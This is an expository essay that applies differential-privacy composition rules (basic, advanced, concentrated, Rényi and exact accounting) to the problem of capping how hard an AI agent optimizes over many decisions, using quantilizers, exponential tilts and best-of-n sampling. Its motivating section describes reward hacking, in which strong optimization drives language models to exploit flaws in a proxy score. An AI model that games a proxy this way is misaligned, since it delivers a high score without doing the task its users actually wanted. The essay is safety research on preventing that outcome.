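# Differential privacy's composition theorems as a model for limiting total optimization across many decisions

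## What a privacy budget is and what a limit on optimization has to do

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for statistics about people. It sets a numerical limit on how much the output of an analysis can depend on any one person's record. Rules called composition theorems combine the limits from separate analyses, so whoever holds the records can fix a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and spend it query by query. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, gave the definition in 2006. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since put differential privacy into practice, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In 2025, NIST finalized guidelines for judging claims about it.

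Research on artificial agents has produced a similar guarantee. An agent that pursues a measurable goal too hard can do damage that the measure doesn't capture. One remedy is to limit how far the agent can depart from some trusted way of behaving. A short proof then bounds the expected damage from a single decision. Since agents make many decisions, the question is whether composition theorems like those of differential privacy can extend this bound to a long series.

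### Differential privacy

Publishing only totals does not keep individual records private. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical database known to include a Mr. X. Someone asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both answers describe a large group, but subtracting one from the other shows whether Mr. X has the trait. The usual defence is to add enough random noise to each answer that the difference no longer establishes anything about one person.

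The definition says how much noise is enough. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set T of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ.

When δ = 0, no output is more than e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour. Because x and x′ can trade places, no output is less than e^−ε times as likely either. The privacy loss of an output y is the logarithm of this ratio, ln(Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y]), and it measures the evidence y provides about which dataset was used. Steinke (2022) explains in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that a large positive loss means x accounts for the output much better than x′ does, and a loss of zero means the output does not help distinguish them. With natural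 logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Randomized response, an old survey technique, illustrates the definition. Suppose a survey asks whether people have cheated on their taxes. Each respondent privately draws a card, which instructs them to answer truthfully with probability 3/4 and to give the opposite answer otherwise. A cheat then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. (For general ε, *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) gives the probability of a truthful answer as e^ε/(1 + e^ε).) An onlooker who thought a respondent had a one-in-ten chance of being a cheat can, on hearing "yes", raise that estimate only to one in four. The survey can still estimate how common cheating is. If a fraction p of the population cheats, the expected share of "yes" answers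 is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% saying "yes" points to about 30% cheating.

The second parameter, δ, exists because the worst outputs may be extremely rare. If an analyst adds noise from a normal distribution, the privacy loss has no upper limit, but it exceeds a moderate ε only with tiny probability. A δ above zero lets the bound fail with that probability. An example from Dwork and colleagues shows why δ has to be very small. An algorithm picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record, so every run exposes somebody. Its output distributions on neighbouring datasets still differ by only 1/n in total probability, which means ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Steinke suggests a δ of at most one in a million with an ε of about 1, and Vadhan and Wang mention ε = 0.1 with δ = 2^−60.

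The guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows, and most of the algorithms that Dwork and Roth present withstand attackers with unlimited computing power. But it covers only the difference that a person's taking part makes, which is narrower than the word "privacy" might suggest. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer and a smoker's insurance premiums go up as a result, differential privacy doesn't cover that increase, because it would have happened whether or not the smoker took part.

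The term "privacy budget" appears in the founding paper, for something that a sequence of queries uses up. Steinke compares it to money, since a designer who gives one query a larger share gets a more accurate answer to it but has less left for the others. Some rationing of this kind is unavoidable because, as Dwork and Roth report, overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any technique.

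### Why hard optimization of a proxy can do harm

What people want from an agent is usually hard to measure, so designers give it a measurable objective, called a proxy, instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose objective includes nothing about causing a crash. A proxy may track the real goal well over ordinary actions, but a search for the highest score tends to lead to unusual ones. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes language models towards kinds of output that were scarce in the data used to build the scoring system, where superficial features start to dominate the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in experiments, summarized in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that as optimization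 against an imperfect learned score continued, performance under a stronger reference score could eventually fall. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when the system merely drew several answers and kept the one with the highest score.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that the effect of selecting hard on a proxy depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme real successes, hard selection keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. Nobody can tell in advance which case applies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that an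 agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities can do better than the status quo even with a poor proxy. Together, these two theorems are a reason to limit optimization rather than give it up.

### Base distribution, quantilizer and exponential tilt

Proxies tend to fail on actions that are rare in ordinary behaviour, so ordinary behaviour is a natural baseline. The base distribution, written p, is a trusted probability distribution over actions. It might give the chance that a competent human would take each action, or the chance that a language model would produce each answer before any tuning. Mild optimization here means raising the proxy score while limiting how far the choice departs from p. The phrase is also used more loosely. GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization*, a reference page on a discussion site, gives the example of an agent that paints one car pink, as asked, and then stops.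 The same page explains that a "good enough" threshold does not guarantee this, because an agent that accepts any plan above the threshold may accept an extreme one, such as building a second agent that maximizes.

The q-quantilizer, which the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor introduced, limits the departure directly. It ranks all actions by the proxy, keeps actions from the top of the list until their base probabilities add up to q, and samples from those in proportion to p. With a thousand equally likely actions and q = 0.1, it picks one of the hundred highest-ranked at random. At q = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer.

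The exponential tilt keeps every action in play and reweights them all. If f(a) is the proxy score of action a, the tilt chooses a with probability

p(a) · exp(f(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A large β leaves the base distribution nearly untouched. As β approaches zero, the tilt turns into plain maximization over the actions that the base allows.

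The formula gives the rule μ that maximizes (expected proxy) − β · KL(μ‖p). Define the log ratio of an action as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimizing rule to its probability under p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average log ratio over the rule's own choices. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), whose β is the inverse of this one, rewrites the expression being maximized as β ln Z − β · KL(μ‖tilt). The first term does not depend on μ, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the tilt is the unique best rule. No other rule with the same KL from p has a higher expected proxy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes this trade-off as the target of many reinforcement learning methods for training language models.

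Neither rule corrects a bad proxy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, works out how a bad proxy affects the tilt. If two outputs are equally likely under the base and the proxy wrongly scores the worse one 2 points higher, the tilt at β = 1 picks the worse output e², or about 7.4, times as often as the better one. Halving β raises that factor to about 55.

### The bound for a single decision

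For the quantilizer there is a guarantee that holds however bad the proxy is. Write Q(a) for the probability that a q-quantilizer chooses action a. The actions it keeps have total base probability q, so rescaling them to add up to one multiplies each by 1/q. A discarded action has probability zero, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets only the part of its share that fits. In every case

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

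Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under p.

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected loss is at most ten times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. For example, if a human clerk's choices cause an average hidden loss of $5 each, a 0.1-quantilizer that uses those choices as its base distribution has an expected hidden loss of at most $50 per choice.

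The proof uses only the sign of c, so the bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or has thought of the kind of harm involved. The figure of ten is a worst case, which arises when all the cost falls in the tenth of actions that the proxy ranks highest. If cost is unrelated to the proxy, the expected cost does not rise.

The guarantee follows from the cap on probabilities, and any rule with the same guarantee must obey that cap. If c is 1 on one action and 0 on all others, the cost bound means that the rule picks that action at most 1/q times as often as p does. Among rules under such a cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy, because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows and gives the rest none. The exponential tilt has a comparable cap only when the proxy has a bounded range. If all scores lie within a span R, a similar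 argument gives a factor of e^(R/β) in place of 1/q.

The bound is less reassuring when actions in the base distribution risk large losses, even if gains offset those losses on average. Suppose ordinary actions are equally likely to gain 100 or lose 100. Their average outcome is zero, but their expected loss is 50 if gains aren't counted, and a misleading proxy could select only the losing actions. MIRI lists this as one of the weaknesses of quantilizers, which do poorly where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

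### Two guarantees side by side

The quantilizer's bound has the same mathematical form as differential privacy with δ = 0. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, restate that definition in an equivalent form: for every non-negative function of the output, the expected value on one dataset is at most e^ε times the expected value on its neighbour. The quantilizer's bound replaces e^ε with 1/q and the function with a cost, so a 0.1-quantilizer corresponds to an ε of ln 10, about 2.3 nats.

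Each guarantee also protects against an adversary. In privacy, the adversary is a person trying to learn about another person. For the quantilizer, GreaterWrong describes an imagined opponent who may make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, so long as the status quo stays only moderately bad. This opponent can make any action that is very rare in the base distribution extremely harmful, so the agent does better by spreading its choices.

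| | Differential privacy | q-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee compares | One algorithm's outputs on two neighbouring datasets | The optimizing rule's choices and the base distribution's choices |
| What it bounds | The privacy loss, between −ε and ε when δ = 0 | The log ratio, at most ln(1/q) |
| Who the adversary is | An analyst with any outside knowledge | Whoever places hidden costs on actions, while the base's expected cost stays low |

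The privacy bound limits the log ratio from both above and below, whereas a quantilizer may drop an action altogether, which sends that action's log ratio to minus infinity. Only the upper bound matters for limiting harm.

A privacy guarantee does not ensure mild optimization, even when the private mechanism has the same formula as the tilt. The exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy, samples outcomes with probability proportional to the exponential of a quality score. In the version that *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling* (2021) gives, that exponential multiplies a base measure, exactly as in the tilt. But the privacy guarantee compares the tilts for two neighbouring datasets, not a tilt with its base. If no single person's data can change the score much, the mechanism can depart very far from its base and still be private. Limiting optimization therefore requires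 measuring the departure from the base directly.

### A thousand decisions

When q = 0.1, the 1/q bound still limits the expected harm from each of a thousand decisions, taken alone, to ten times its base level. But some harms come from a pattern across decisions that are harmless one by one, as with Mr. X and the two totals. For those harms, the factors can multiply, in the worst case to 10^1000.

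An optimization budget would limit an agent's total departure from the base distribution over a whole series of decisions. To work like a privacy budget, it needs a measure of departure for each decision and a rule for adding the measures up. The rule has to hold when later decisions depend on the outcomes of earlier ones, and the total has to imply an upper limit on expected harm. The budget must also be large enough for the agent to be useful.

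Taylor left a form of this problem open in 2015, asking whether some reasonable condition on costs would make it safe to quantilize each decision separately. No one appears to have developed a complete theory of an optimization budget since.

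## How privacy losses add up over many queries

Differential privacy has several rules for adding up privacy losses, and their totals for the same queries can differ by a factor of two or more. Suppose a hospital answers 100 questions about its patients and adds fresh noise to each answer, so that each answer satisfies ε = 0.1 with δ = 0. The simplest rule gives a total ε of 10. If the hospital accepts a δ of one in 100,000 for the whole series, a rule from 2010 gives about 5.85, and the best possible rule gives about 4.31. The hospital's answers are the same in all three cases, and the totals shrink only because the reasoning about unlikely outcomes improves. An optimization budget would have to use the same reasoning to get similar reductions, and that reasoning relies on specific properties of the privacy loss.

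### Basic composition

Take two neighbouring datasets x and x′ and k algorithms, each with its own independent noise. The probability of a whole list of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the single answers, on x as on x′. Dividing one product by the other and taking the logarithm gives

total loss = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ,

where each term is the privacy loss of one answer. If no single loss lies outside the range from −ε to ε, the total cannot lie outside the range from −kε to kε. This proves the basic composition theorem: k queries at ε cost kε. With unequal limits, the total is their sum.

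If each algorithm also has its own δ, the δs add up too (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015, *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*). A hundred queries, each with a δ of one in a million, have a combined δ of one in 10,000.

An analyst may choose later questions after seeing earlier answers without upsetting the argument. Each probability then becomes a probability given the answers so far, and the same product results. The only requirement is that each algorithm keeps to its limit whatever the earlier answers were. (The limits themselves stay fixed in advance here; choosing them along the way takes extra tools.)

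Steinke shows that nobody can improve on this rule when δ = 0. His example uses Laplace noise, whose probability falls off exponentially on either side of zero. Suppose that including one particular person raises all 100 true counts by one. If the noise pushes every published answer upwards, each answer carries the full loss of 0.1, and the total is exactly 10. The chance of this is 2^−100, less than one in 10^30, but a guarantee with δ = 0 has to cover it.

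### Advanced composition

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010 that a small allowance for such outcomes can lower the total a great deal. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, state their theorem as follows. If k algorithms each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then together they satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differential privacy for any δ′ above zero, with

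ε′ = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For the hospital, δ′ is 0.00001 and ln(1/δ′) is about 11.5. The first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05, which gives the total of 5.85.

The second term bounds the average total loss, and the first allows for random variation above that average. Randomized response shows why the average is so small. At ε = 0.1, a respondent answers truthfully with probability about 0.525. A truthful answer has a loss of +0.1 and a false one a loss of −0.1, so the mean loss is 0.1 × (0.525 − 0.475) = 0.005, a twentieth of the limit. Over 100 answers, the average total is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. A total of 10 would require 100 truthful answers in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^28.

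Neither total protects patients much, though. An observer who starts with a one-in-ten suspicion about a patient could end up 99.96% sure if the total loss reached 10, and about 97% sure if it reached 5.85. A hospital that wants a total near 1 has to add more noise to each answer, and a better composition theorem reduces the amount it has to add.

The proof is easiest to follow for algorithms with δ = 0. We only need to show that the total loss exceeds ε′ with probability at most δ′. Any set of outcomes can be split into those with a loss of at most ε′, which are at most e^ε′ times as likely on x as on x′, and the rest, which have a combined probability of at most δ′ on x. Adding these two bounds gives (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy.

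The next step is to bound the mean loss of one query. Write P(y) and Q(y) for the probabilities of output y on x and on x′. The mean loss is the KL divergence of P from Q, the sum over all outputs of P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)). The divergence in the opposite direction is never negative, so adding it can only make the expression larger:

mean loss ≤ sum over y of (P(y) − Q(y)) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

Every logarithm in the sum lies between −ε and ε. Each difference P(y) − Q(y) is, in absolute value, at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller of the two probabilities, and these smaller probabilities sum to at most one. The mean loss is therefore at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is close to ε² when ε is small.

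Steinke gets half of that with a different argument. The average of e^−L under P is 1, because averaging Q(y)/P(y) under P adds up the probabilities in Q. By Hoeffding's lemma, if L lies between −ε and ε, then the average of e^(tL) is at most exp(t · mean + t²ε²/2) for every number t. Setting t = −1 gives 1 ≤ exp(−mean + ε²/2), so the mean is at most ε²/2. At ε = 0.1 that is 0.005, almost exactly the figure for randomized response.

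The remaining part of each loss is its deviation from the value expected given all the earlier answers. This deviation has mean zero at every step, whatever has happened before, so the running sum is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. If each step is bounded, a large sum is unlikely, and Azuma's inequality bounds its probability. When each step can vary only within an interval of width 2ε, the sum after k steps exceeds a with probability at most exp(−a²/(2kε²)). Setting this equal to δ′ and solving for a gives ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)), the first term of the theorem. Rogers, Samorodnitsky and colleagues (2023) describe this combination of a martingale and a concentration inequality as the way composition bounds work in *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms*.

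### What each assumption does

Basic composition needs only an upper limit on each loss to bound the total. Advanced composition also needs a lower limit. Suppose an algorithm always outputs "a" on x, while on x′ it outputs "a" with probability e^−0.1, or about 0.905, and "b" otherwise. On x the loss is always 0.1, so the mean equals the maximum, and the total over 100 queries is always 10. Pure differential privacy rules this algorithm out because "b" is possible on x′ and impossible on x. Without a lower limit, the mean need not be of order ε², and allowing a small δ′ does not lower the bound on the total.

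The martingale step also requires the lower limit. Azuma's inequality uses the distance between the lowest and highest possible loss, which is 2ε only because the loss is limited on both sides.

The proof doesn't require the queries to be independent. The analyst can react to earlier answers, as long as the limits hold at each step given everything that came before. Kairouz and colleagues model this as a game. In each round, an adversary picks two neighbouring datasets, a query and a private algorithm, receives an output from one of the two datasets, and uses it to plan the next round. The adversary wins by working out whether the outputs come from the first dataset of each pair or the second. The theorem holds against every such adversary, provided each round uses fresh noise.

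Several query systems may also hold data on the same people, and an analyst could switch between them. Vadhan and Wang proved that the advanced and optimal totals still hold in that case if every system has δ = 0. Rogers and colleagues cite a later theorem that covers systems with δ above zero.

The last assumption is that someone accepts a positive δ′. If the individual queries have δ = 0, basic composition still limits the hospital's total loss to 10, even in the exceptional cases, but if their δ is positive, the loss in those cases can be unlimited.

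### When the advanced rule is worse

For ten queries at ε = 0.1, the basic rule bounds the total privacy loss at 1 and the advanced rule at about 1.62. The advanced rule's allowance for bad luck is too large for so few queries, because even the worst luck cannot take the total above 1. Setting the two bounds equal shows that the advanced rule gives the lower one when k is larger than 2 ln(1/δ′)/(2 − e^ε)², which here means from 29 queries on. If ε is ln 2 (about 0.69) or more, the advanced rule never gives the lower bound, because its second term alone is at least kε. Both rules are valid, so an analyst can always use the lower figure.

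The allowance for bad luck grows with the square root of k, but the average grows in proportion to k, so in a very long series the average becomes the larger part of the privacy loss. At 10,000 queries, the 2010 formula gives about 48 for the allowance and 105 for the average. The popular summary that privacy loss grows like √k therefore holds only when k is not too large, and Vadhan and Wang state it only for k below 1/ε², which is 100 in this example. Beyond that, each further query adds roughly ε² instead of ε, which is still a large reduction when ε is small.

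### The exact total

Kairouz and colleagues found the tightest possible bound on total privacy loss when all queries have the same privacy limits. They treat the attacker as a statistician who tests which of two datasets produced the answers. The test can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real difference, and differential privacy limits how small both error rates can be at once.

Randomized response is the worst case among ε-differentially private algorithms. For any such algorithm and any two neighbouring datasets, the algorithm's output distribution can be reproduced exactly in two steps. The first applies randomized response, with the same ε, to a single bit that identifies which dataset is in use. The second processes the result without looking at the data again. Because this processing cannot add evidence about which dataset was used, 100 queries at ε = 0.1 never reveal more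 than 100 randomized responses at the same ε.

For randomized response, the arithmetic is elementary. If l of the k responses are truthful, the total loss is (2l − k)ε, and l follows a binomial distribution with success probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The smallest valid δ for a total of ε′ is

δ = sum over l of Pr[l] · max(0, 1 − e^(ε′ − (2l − k)ε)).

With δ at 0.00001, this gives 4.31 for 100 queries and 0.994 for ten, just below the basic total of 1. Part of the improvement over the advanced rule comes from the factor after the dot. The proof of the advanced theorem treats every outcome with a loss above ε′ as a complete failure, whereas the definition of differential privacy weights these outcomes by how far the loss exceeds ε′. For 100 queries, the loss exceeds 4.31 with a probability of about 0.00005, five times δ, but mostly by a small margin.

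For the hospital, the saving over the 2010 formula is about 26%. Murtagh and Vadhan report savings of 30 to 40% in their own calculations. They note that growth with √k is unavoidable even for randomized response, so better theorems can improve only the constants.

In practice, queries often have unequal limits. The exact formula must then consider every subset of the queries, because the total depends on which responses are truthful as well as how many. For 100 queries, there are 2^100 subsets. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the exact total is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. This is true even when every δ is zero and the limits add up to a small constant.

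They also found an algorithm that approximates the exact total as closely as the user likes, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of queries and the precision. They built it into a tool for research data repositories. People who deposit a sensitive dataset use the tool to divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to release and to see how accurate each one would be.

### Concentrated and Rényi privacy

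Concentrated differential privacy replaces ε and δ with a single number, ρ, which is easy to add up. An algorithm satisfies it if, for every t ≥ 0 and every pair of neighbouring datasets,

average of e^(tL) ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ).

The right-hand side is the value for a normally distributed loss with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so the definition requires the risk from large losses to be no greater than under that distribution. Adding normal noise to a count meets this requirement exactly, with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the most one person can change the count and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

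Steinke derives a version of advanced composition from three facts. An algorithm with limit ε has a ρ of at most ε²/2, by the same Hoeffding argument that bounds the mean. The values of ρ simply add, and they also do so when later queries depend on earlier answers. And a total of ρ converts back into an ordinary guarantee with

ε′ = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Each of the hospital's queries has a ρ of 0.005, so the total is 0.5 and ε′ is about 5.30. This is lower than 5.85 only because the bound on the mean is sharper. A more careful conversion in the same survey lowers ε′ to about 4.73.

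| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic rule | Advanced rule (2010) | Concentrated privacy, simple conversion | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.62 | 1.57 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 | 5.30 | 4.31 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 20.2 | 17.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 | 98.0 | 91.7 |

All columns except the basic one allow a δ of 0.00001 for the whole series.

Suppose a statistics office wants to publish 10,000 counts with a total ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, and one person could change every count by one. Under the basic rule, each count needs Laplace noise with an average size of 10,000, while under concentrated privacy, noise with an average size of about 490 is enough.

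Working with ρ also lets the hospital wait until the end to convert to ε and allow for bad luck. Suppose ten departments of the hospital each run ten of the queries. If each department reports only that its ε is 1, the lowest total ε anyone can prove from those reports with the rules above is far above 5.30, even though the queries are the same. If each department instead reports a ρ of 0.05, the hospital can add these to get 0.5, which converts to an ε of 5.30.

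Rényi privacy keeps a more detailed record. The Rényi divergence of order λ is

D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln(average under P of (P/Q)^(λ−1)).

The Rényi divergence of order λ is close to the mean privacy loss when λ is near 1, and it approaches the largest possible loss as λ grows. Concentrated differential privacy requires this divergence to be at most ρλ for every λ above 1. Rényi differential privacy allows a different limit at each order, which suits algorithms whose losses don't resemble a normal distribution. When queries are combined, their limits add at each order. For adaptive queries, Vadhan and Wang give the rule that the divergence for two steps together is at most the divergence of the first step plus the largest divergence of the second over all results of the first.

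### Computing the whole distribution

All of these methods summarize the distribution of the privacy loss with a few numbers, which discards some information. Koskela and Honkela (2021), in *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT*, point out that converting Rényi limits back to ε and δ is lossy. They compute with the full distribution instead.

The method lists the possible values of each query's privacy loss on an evenly spaced grid, with their probabilities. Combining these lists by convolution gives the distribution of the total loss when the losses are independent. The fast Fourier transform turns convolution into ordinary multiplication, so a thousand identical queries require little more than raising some numbers to the thousandth power. The method rounds each loss up to the next grid point so that rounding can't understate the total, and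 the paper bounds the other numerical errors.

In one example, the computed δ for 20 queries with binomial noise at ε = 1 is about 0.0000238 on a grid of 100,000 points. With 100 million points, it is 0.0000235, and the error bound falls below a hundred-millionth. The method achieves this accuracy without producing a simple formula, and someone has to find the worst pair of loss distributions for each kind of algorithm by hand before running the computation.

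### Accounting for the training of a language model

Training a model takes thousands of small updates to its parameters, and each update can reveal something about the training data. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a Google language model with a billion parameters that they trained from scratch with differential privacy. They called it the largest openly released model of its kind at the time.

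The training method turns every update into a noisy query. It picks a random batch of text sequences and computes a parameter change for each one. It shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit down to that limit, adds the changes together, and adds normally distributed noise to the sum. VaultGemma was trained with 100,000 updates, an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the limit. The team's accounting software, which uses the full distribution of the privacy loss, gave a total of ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10.

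The total ε is this low because the batches were drawn at random, an effect known as privacy amplification by subsampling. If every sequence had taken part in every update, each update would have a ρ of about 1.3, and composition would give a total ε near 136,000 by the conversion formula above. The training data held 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or roughly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. A given sequence therefore had about a one in 25,000 chance of entering any one batch, and entered about four batches during training. An attacker who sees the updates doesn't know which four, and this uncertainty greatly reduces the privacy loss per update.

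The updates are adaptive queries, since each one starts from the parameters that the previous ones produced. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) explains why a fixed calculation can still cover them. One sequence can shift the sum by at most the fixed size, whatever the current parameters are, so the same pair of one-dimensional distributions covers the worst case at every step. The software only has to compose that pair with itself 100,000 times.

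VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, but a person's data may fill several. The training mixture could include one document up to seven times, and the accounting treats repeated sequences as separate. For a sequence that occurred seven times, the guarantee would weaken to an ε of 14, which offers almost no protection. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless detected no memorized text when they prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages, while all the earlier Gemma models in their comparison had memorized some. Private training made the model less capable, so it performs about as well as models trained without privacy protection did some five years earlier.

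A privacy total also covers only the data it was computed for. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning VaultGemma on new sensitive text, in one condition with a separate privacy budget of ε = 5. The budget for VaultGemma's original training and the budget for fine-tuning each cover only the data used in that stage.

Zhao and colleagues apply the same accounting to reinforcement learning in which a model produces several solutions to each problem and training reinforces the ones that a checking program accepts. They limit the combined influence of all the solutions to one problem, add noise once and compose the privacy losses over the updates, with a total ε of 8 per run. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 2.65 percentage points higher than in a control run without the reward signal. With enough noise for a total ε of 1,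 accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points.

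## Choosing how to measure the optimization in one decision

The log ratio measures how much more often the optimizing rule takes an action than the base distribution does. It differs from action to action, so an optimization budget needs a way to reduce these values to one number per decision. The choice matters a lot for rare harms. Suppose the base distribution takes some disastrous action once in a million decisions, and the rule has a budget of one nat per decision. If the budget limits the largest log ratio, the rule takes that action at most 2.7 times in a million. If it limits the average log ratio, the rule can take the action almost one time in ten.

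### Four measures

Write μ for the optimizing rule and p for the base distribution. The max-divergence is the largest log ratio over all actions, while the KL divergence is the average over the rule's own choices. The Rényi divergence of order λ, which privacy accounting also uses, runs from KL at λ = 1 towards the max-divergence as λ grows. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proves that it never decreases as the order rises, so a limit at one order also holds at every lower order. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of μ/p under μ, minus 1. It contains the same information as the Rényi divergence of order 2, since χ² = e^(D₂) − 1. One nat at order 2 is a χ² of 1.72. (Some papers define χ² as half of this.)

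All the log-based measures give the same value for a 0.1-quantilizer, because every action it keeps has the same log ratio, 2.3 nats. The measures differ when the log ratio varies between actions. For example, a rule might sample from the base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise pick one particular action whose base probability is one in a million. Its max-divergence is 9.2 nats and its order-2 divergence is 4.6, but its KL divergence is only 0.08.

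Limits on max-divergence and on Rényi divergence at each order add over successive decisions, as they do for privacy losses. The total KL of two decisions equals the KL of the first plus the average KL of the second over the outcomes that the rule's first decision produces. For chi-squared, 1 + χ² multiplies, so ten decisions with a χ² of 1 each can reach a total χ² of 1,023.

The Rényi composition rule loses little precision. *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy* (2024) describes Rényi privacy, taken over all orders, as the only notion of its kind whose composition theorem is exactly tight when an analyst adaptively chooses unequal steps.

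### What one nat permits

To find the worst case for a harmful action with base probability b, lump all other actions together. Lumping cannot increase any of these divergences, so a rule that takes the harmful action with probability x has to satisfy the limit for just two outcomes. Under max-divergence, one nat means x ≤ e·b. At order 2, it means

x²/b + (1 − x)²/(1 − b) ≤ e,

which rearranges to x ≤ b + √((e − 1) · b(1 − b)). Under KL, the condition is

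x · ln(x/b) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − b)) ≤ 1.

This has no simple solution, but when b is one in a million, the two sides are equal at x = 0.0951, where the first term is about 1.09 and the second about −0.09. A rule can reach each of these maximums by raising the harmful action's probability to x and reducing the probabilities of all other actions by the same factor.

Mironov shows that if the divergence of any order λ above 1 is at most B, then x ≤ (e^B · b)^((λ−1)/λ). At order 2 with B equal to one nat, this bound on x is 0.00165, about a quarter more than the true maximum of 0.00131. At order 10, the bound is almost exact.

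The last column of the table applies these maximums to the earlier example of a clerk whose choices cause an average hidden loss of $5. It assumes that the whole loss comes from one action, which costs $5 million and which the clerk takes once in a million decisions.

| One nat of | Inequality for the harmful action | Highest probability, b = 0.000001 | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
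| Max-divergence | x ≤ e·b | 0.0000027 | $14 |
| Rényi, order 10 | x ≤ (e·b)^0.9 | 0.0000098 | $49 |
| Rényi, order 2 (χ² = 1.72) | x ≤ b + √((e − 1)·b(1 − b)) | 0.0013 | $6,600 |
| KL | x·ln(x/b) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − b)) ≤ 1 | 0.095 | $476,000 |

KL permits so much because it weights each outcome's log ratio by how often the outcome occurs under the rule. Making the disaster 95,000 times as likely gives it a log ratio of 11.5 nats, but it still happens less than one time in ten. To guarantee the 2.7 in a million that max-divergence gives, a designer would have to limit KL to about one millionth of a nat, which would leave the rule almost no room to improve anything.

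Apart from max-divergence, all these measures give a weaker guarantee for rarer events. In Mironov's example, with a divergence of 0.1 at order 10, a probability of one half can rise to 0.586, a factor of 1.2, while a probability of one in a million can rise by a factor of 4.4. He points out that this creates a practical burden, because people must estimate the baseline risk before they can judge whether the added risk is acceptable.

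### Best-of-n sampling on the scale

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy score, is perhaps the simplest way to optimize a language model's output. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for the probability that it returns a given answer. Suppose that no two answers have the same score. Let F be the base probability of a score no higher than the given answer's, and F⁻ the base probability of a strictly lower one. Best-of-n returns the answer with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, because every sample must score no higher and at least one must be the answer itself. The difference F − F⁻ is the answer's base probability, and the slope of tⁿ is at most n for t between 0 and 1, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely. This is the same cap as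 for a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so the max-divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is lower, at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value, is only an upper bound. If the base model has just two equally likely answers, the KL can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, yet the expression gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. Tracking optimization with this expression can therefore overestimate the KL but never underestimate it. The error is small when no single answer is likely, because it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if every answer has a base probability of at most δ.
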